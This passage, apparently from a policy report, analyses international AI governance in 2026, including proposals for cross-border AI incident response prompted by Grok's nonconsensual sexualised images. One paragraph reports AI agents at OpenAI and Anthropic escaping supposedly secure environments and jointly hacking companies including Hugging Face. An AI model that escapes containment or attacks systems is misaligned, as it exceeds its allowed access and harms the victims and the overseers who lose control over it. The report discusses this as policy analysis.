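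Gobind was more concerned with enforcement. Malaysia had established a regional AI Safety Network while chairing ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in 2025, and its government expected to bring an AI governance bill to parliament in 2026. Gobind warned that standards and laws would be "just strong on paper" unless each country had an agency able to enforce them. He wanted countries to build these agencies first and then learn from one another through ASEAN. His examples were online scams, deepfakes and harm to children and older people, all of which a national agency can act on without access to a frontier lab.

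Hodes himself has said little to support this case. He came closest on 19 February, when he and Miailhe asked companies to treat governments, "including middle powers", as co-authors of standards. At the press briefing he spoke about meeting more often and building "infrastructure for advanced coordination", and left the argument about the Global South to Miailhe, Dwan and Brakel. He clearly supports including these countries, since as an organiser he helped give their ministers a platform, but he has not explained how they would change what a frontier lab does.

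### The objection that middle powers lack leverage

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that they mostly cannot. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* predates the New Delhi summit and does not mention AISC or Hodes, but its argument applies to much of what AISC's guests said. The United States and China develop frontier AI, and Leicht sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its policy. He expects that a company facing a burdensome foreign rule would ask the American government for help, and that few allies would risk retaliation. Foreign rules used to work best when mid-level officials negotiated them quietly, but he argues that this opportunity has gone now that presidents and voters care about AI.

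Leicht also believes that the attempt does harm, because Americans come to associate AI safety with foreign control and governments elsewhere lose trust in advisers who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He wants safety advocates to help middle powers defend themselves against AI-aided crime and terrorism, protect their workers and economies, and avoid conflicts over AI. These tasks are within a government's own power, and he thinks too few people are working on them.

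The best reply is that middle powers can be useful without forcing anyone to do anything. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI, technically capable states that both sides trust can mediate between them and certify systems. Singapore's work with Chinese and American researchers is a modest example. But mediation works only when both sides want a deal, so this reply depends on Washington and Beijing deciding to cooperate.

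A second reply is based on procurement and testing, where the two sides are closer than they appear. Gobind's enforcement agency and Teo's testing tools would protect people at home, which is what Leicht recommends. If many countries adopted the same tests, companies would have a commercial reason to build safer products for all of them. Technical standards also attract less political attention than treaties. Shared tests would probably improve the products companies sell abroad, but they would do little about a dangerous model that a lab keeps for its own use, which is closer to Tallinn's worry.

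Leicht accepts that middle powers could affect AI development if they first became strong enough, and that some already hold important positions in the supply chain for computer chips, although using those positions as a weapon would be ruinous. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, also recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, among other strategies. On the evidence from New Delhi, Leicht is right that middle powers need to build their own strength before they seek influence. The ministers' most practical proposals started with domestic measures, and the claims about collective power came mostly from people who would not have to act on them.

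### Criticism from two attendees

Two people who attended both the main summit and AISC's events wrote that AISC's were better organised and more focused. They found the main summit crowded and hard to navigate, and its panels vague. At AISC, they could question leading researchers after the sessions. They praised a presentation that quantified the risk of AI-aided cyberattacks, and a frank discussion on the second day about the tension between seeking cooperation with China and restricting its access to technology.

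They mainly criticised the fact that the people in the room largely agreed with one another. They were especially disappointed by the workshop on red lines, which the organisers of the Global Call helped to lead. AI Safety Connect had planned it to find limits that different countries already accept and could turn into global mechanisms. The two attendees heard familiar arguments, and they thought the proposed limits set far too low a bar, such as not letting AI kill people or produce images of child abuse. Nobody explained how to enforce even these. The attendees also wrote that many policymakers, when pressed, could not give evidence for their claims about risk.

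Both writers said they were new to policy and acknowledged that the meetings might have had effects they could not see. They may also have judged the low limits too harshly, because diplomats often begin with what nobody will oppose. The advertised speakers included officials from Denmark, Brazil, Japan and Singapore, who could at least take a minimum list back to their governments. The complaint about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because the workshop's stated aim was to govern unacceptable risks as well as define them. Two days later, Gobind gave AISC's audience the same warning about rules that no institution can enforce.

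## A plan for responding to AI incidents across borders, March to December 2026

Soon after the New Delhi summit, Hodes published his most detailed proposals in a Just Security article, *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. They cover what governments should do when an AI system harms people in many countries at once. The article uses "we" throughout, although Hodes is its only known author.

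### The Grok case

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and works inside the social network X. In December 2025 it began producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. DiResta and Szóka (2026) explain in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that users could upload a photograph and ask Grok to replace the person's clothes with a transparent or skimpy bikini. Hodes puts the output at thousands of images an hour, including some of children.

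Several governments acted within days. xAI then stopped Grok from making such images in countries where they are illegal, but users elsewhere could still make them. Hodes took this as proof that the company would do only the minimum in each country.

Hodes calls this a failure "of infrastructure rather than political will". Governments wanted to act, but they had no diplomatic channel for a rapid joint response to an AI harm. Such channels exist only for a few older problems, including cybercrime, where members of the Budapest Convention can reach one another at any hour. He argues that if governments cannot stop something that everyone thinks is wrong, they will do worse when they disagree, or when the danger is an AI-aided biological weapon or cyberattack.

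The case was harder than he suggests. He answers the objection about American free speech by correctly pointing out that no country protects child sexual abuse material. But Grok also produced undressed images of adults, and national laws on those images differ. xAI's country-by-country restriction depended on that difference. It also doesn't follow that governments will handle more serious cases worse. They may cooperate more readily against a threat to their own security than against harm to private individuals, as the nuclear powers did during the Cold War.

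Some analysts also doubt that uneven national rules are a failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats them as a reality that companies must deal with. Malaysia and Indonesia could ban Grok quickly partly because they did not need any other country's consent. But their bans did not help victims whose pictures a user in another country had uploaded, which is the strongest point in Hodes's favour.

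### What Hodes proposes

Hodes concedes that dialogue alone does not solve problems, and his proposals go well beyond AISC's meetings. He wants a standing Rapid Response Network of AI safety institutes from the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. Each institute would make a binding commitment to send the others its data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border.

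The network would grow out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, provided that China's counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Network, joined properly. Hodes uses the group's older name; in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Neither India nor China was among the founding members in 2024, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. As the new name suggests, the members mainly compare ways of testing models, so Hodes's plan would have measurement specialists run an emergency service.

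Alongside the network, governments would sign incident notification agreements, committing to tell each other quickly about a serious AI harm. When a regulator found such a harm, its counterparts would have a legal duty to respond "within their domestic capabilities". Because national laws differ, Hodes suggests a minimum response that every signatory could manage under its existing laws, but he does not specify what it would be. He compares the agreements to nuclear hotlines and thinks governments could have them working within months, because they need no new treaty body.

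He also wants countries to recognise each other's safety assessments, using the OECD's AI principles as a common basis. Canada, for example, would accept the results of tests by Japan's institute. Hodes expects this to end regulatory arbitrage, but it could easily encourage it. Unless all the tests are equally strict, a company can take its model to the most lenient institute and use the result everywhere. The OECD principles would not prevent this, because they are general statements about trustworthy AI with no test procedures or pass marks, and China does not adhere to them.

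Chan, Alden and Bjola made a narrower proposal in *G7 France*, before the G7's June 2026 summit in Évian. They asked the seven governments to accept each other's assessments of high-risk AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and to share reports of incidents in critical sectors. Seven allies could agree on common tests more easily than Hodes's larger group, but without China their agreement would not cover many of the most widely used models.

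Hodes's most distant goal is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needs something similar for AI. Altman and two OpenAI co-founders had proposed such an agency in 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported them, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hodes wants the faster measures first because he believes ratifying the IAEA took a decade.

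The International Atomic Energy Agency took less than four years to set up, not a decade. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. A decade is right only if one counts from the failed American plan of 1946. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions to govern AI instead of one agency, an outcome closer to Hodes's interim measures than to his final goal.

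### The Grok case under this system

| Stage | What happened | What the plan would add |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Users found that Grok would undress people in photographs, and major governments reacted within days. | Nothing, because the plan includes no monitoring of its own. |
| Alert | Governments made separate inquiries. India demanded compliance reports, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents. | The first institute to confirm the harm would send its data to the others within 24 to 48 hours. |
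| National action | Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain opened an investigation, France raided X's Paris offices, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. | Every signatory would owe at least the minimum response. |
| xAI's reaction | xAI blocked the images where they were illegal. | No direct change, because each government could still enforce only its own law. |

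The Grok images continued in some countries because the laws there were weaker or because regulators had little power over a foreign company, and a formal alert would have changed neither. Governments already had the information they needed about Grok, though an alert might have saved a few days in countries that were slow to notice, and shared test results would have spared regulators some duplicate work.

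The duty to respond could matter more, depending on the minimum response it requires. A duty to acknowledge the alert and preserve evidence would have achieved little, since the European Commission had already ordered X to preserve its documents. A duty to suspend the image function would have helped victims, but a government with no law against the images could not have accepted it. Hodes wants a minimum that every signatory can meet under its present laws, so the signatory with the weakest laws would in effect set the minimum.

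Governments can also put pressure on companies without an agreement. A large customer can sometimes get a company to act faster than a foreign regulator can. Lawfare, an online journal of security law, points out that American federal agencies must reassess an AI system they use when it presents a serious risk, and describes Grok as a test of whether they would do so.

Hodes also considers it significant that xAI was not among the 16 companies that gave the White House voluntary safety commitments, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in 2024. This is weak evidence about xAI's attitude to such promises, because it did sign the Seoul commitments on severe risks, though these offered little protection against sexualised images. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also announced an agreement in May 2026 to test xAI's models before release, according to *A summer of AI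 summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### Who could make the commitments binding, and how soon

AI safety institutes usually have no power to regulate, so they cannot make binding promises on behalf of their countries. Their governments would have to make those promises and then authorize the institutes to collect and send the data. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds the same weakness in Washington and Beijing, where the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, which rests with officials who are unable to test them.

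The American government widened this gap in June 2026. An executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give it access to some frontier models up to 30 days before release. As Tanner and colleagues explain, the order gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American safety institute, got only a consultative role. A Rapid Response Network that relied on the safety institute might therefore contact the wrong agency.

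Hodes could have drawn stronger support for his argument about speed from nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation may cross borders. That convention is a closer model for Hodes's agreements than the hotline, which lets leaders talk but does not oblige them to do anything. It shows that governments can agree to binding duties within months, although both it and the hotline agreement came soon after events that had badly frightened governments.

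Chatham House similarly argues that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing would hurt politicians more than cooperating. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who need access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

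These obstacles are much more serious for an IAEA-style agency than for notification, because a government can report an incident without opening its laboratories to a rival. Governments could prepare the modest agreements now and leave inspection until they are more frightened, so Hodes's order of work makes sense even if Chatham House is right. The weak point is his insistence on legal duties from the start.

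People who want Washington and Beijing to cooperate mostly ask for less. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* supported official channels, non-binding guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents. After that summit led to plans for a dialogue on AI risks, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended exchanging technical practices without negotiating. The two governments would discuss cyber threats, weapons and unreliable systems, but not export controls or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

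A voluntary exchange of this kind could begin sooner than Hodes's network, but either side could stop it whenever relations worsened, which is when an alert would be most useful.

### What the companies would have to report

Hodes complains that frontier labs have no standard procedure for reporting serious incidents, so their problems stay hidden until they become scandals. Yet none of his main proposals requires a lab to report anything. The institutes and regulators would share what they knew, but the plan leaves open how they would learn about incidents.

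OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann was more specific about this in February, on an AISC panel that Digital Watch transcribed. He called "coordinated transparency and incident reporting" the most critical infrastructure for frontier AI safety. Under a reporting scheme that began with the G7, twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage risks. Cormann wanted the scheme to cover failures and near misses next. He said it could eventually become an international incident response centre that passes alerts between governments and labs and protects companies that report in good faith from legal or commercial penalties.

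Cormann's centre and Hodes's network would complement each other, because the centre would give labs a reason to report and the network would ensure that governments acted on the reports. However, Cormann gave no deadline, and his centre would depend on companies' willingness to use it.

Events in July 2026 were a better test of these ideas than Grok had been. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents, which had been communicating and working together, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. New details were still emerging in August, and members of Congress were demanding an investigation.

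This time outsiders did lack information, and an early alert could have told other companies and governments what to look for in their own systems. But under Hodes's plan the 48 hours would have started only when an institute learned of the attack, and OpenAI would have had no duty to inform one. California already requires developers to report some incidents in four categories of risk, and it has worked with New York on a shared definition of an incident. Hodes's agreements would need a similar reporting requirement and a shared definition, because without the definition two governments could disagree about whether the 48 hours had begun.

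### Rivalry and the institutions

Hodes returned to international governance in *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided* (2026), an essay that Olin Thakur shared online on 10 July. Its summary describes a growing number of summits and declarations, and institutions that are slowly taking shape. Hodes asks whether this system of governance will last or whether rivalry is "quietly hollowing it out before the architecture can set". The summary also mentions ungoverned AI agents as a threat, and the Hugging Face attack in July bore out that warning.

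The evidence on rivalry is less clear. Four days before Thakur's post, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The United States did not boycott it, but took part only at a low level, sending an adviser from the White House science office who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the consultations beforehand, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked capacity-building first. A government's lack of interest in safety may therefore reflect its own development needs and have little to do with the United States or China.

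Rivalry was more obvious in the new organisations each power built. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States already led Pax Silica, a group on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Washington also gathered support for a statement on AI opportunities, and reportedly warned signatories that they could not belong to both camps, according to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026). If smaller countries must choose a side, Hodes's inclusive network will be much harder to build.

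So far neither group has much to do with safety. Experts at a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought China's organisation was largely for show and questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. The two groups are better evidence that countries are divided than that the institutions Hodes wants to use are decaying. The same experts doubted that the September General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their view supports Hodes's decision to include China in his network, since a purely Western one would have little influence over Chinese developers.

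The G7 made some progress on the problem that prompted his article. At Évian its leaders promised to coordinate measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to move away from isolated national rules. They also discussed sharing information on incidents, but their final texts did not mention the G7's reporting scheme, which ministers had updated only weeks earlier.

### AISC in September and the Paris Call

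By September, the agents' attacks had made incident reporting a prominent topic at the United Nations. AISC invited about 300 people to its meeting there, called "Governing at the Speed of AI". *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report, describes a much more practical discussion than AISC's a year before. Haoliang Xu of the UN Development Programme said that if a person had broken into a government system, "we would investigate it, and there'd be legal consequences". He wanted the same for AI agents, with someone held responsible.

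Michael Sellitto of Anthropic asked companies to share vulnerabilities and strange model behaviour before they led to serious incidents. Participants also discussed safe-harbour rules, which would reduce the legal risk for a company that reports a problem before it knows all the facts. These rules conflict somewhat with Xu's demand. A sensible compromise would be to not punish a company for reporting but still hold it liable for the harm, though a lab might still hesitate if prosecutors could use its report as evidence.

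When 21 countries and the European Commission, led by Norway and Finland, appealed for mandatory testing in September, they also called for shared incident reporting. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These proposals are close to the one Hodes made six months earlier, but there is no evidence that any of them came from his.

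They differed more over who should lead. Two days before Altman spoke, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI preferred American leadership. Hodes wants China in the network from the beginning, but China is unlikely to join a body that the United States runs.

Hodes does not appear to have published a more detailed version of his plan since July. The closest thing to it in practice is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, two weeks before Guterres asked states for a global framework within a year. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call improves on Hodes's plan by including the labs, but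 it sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.
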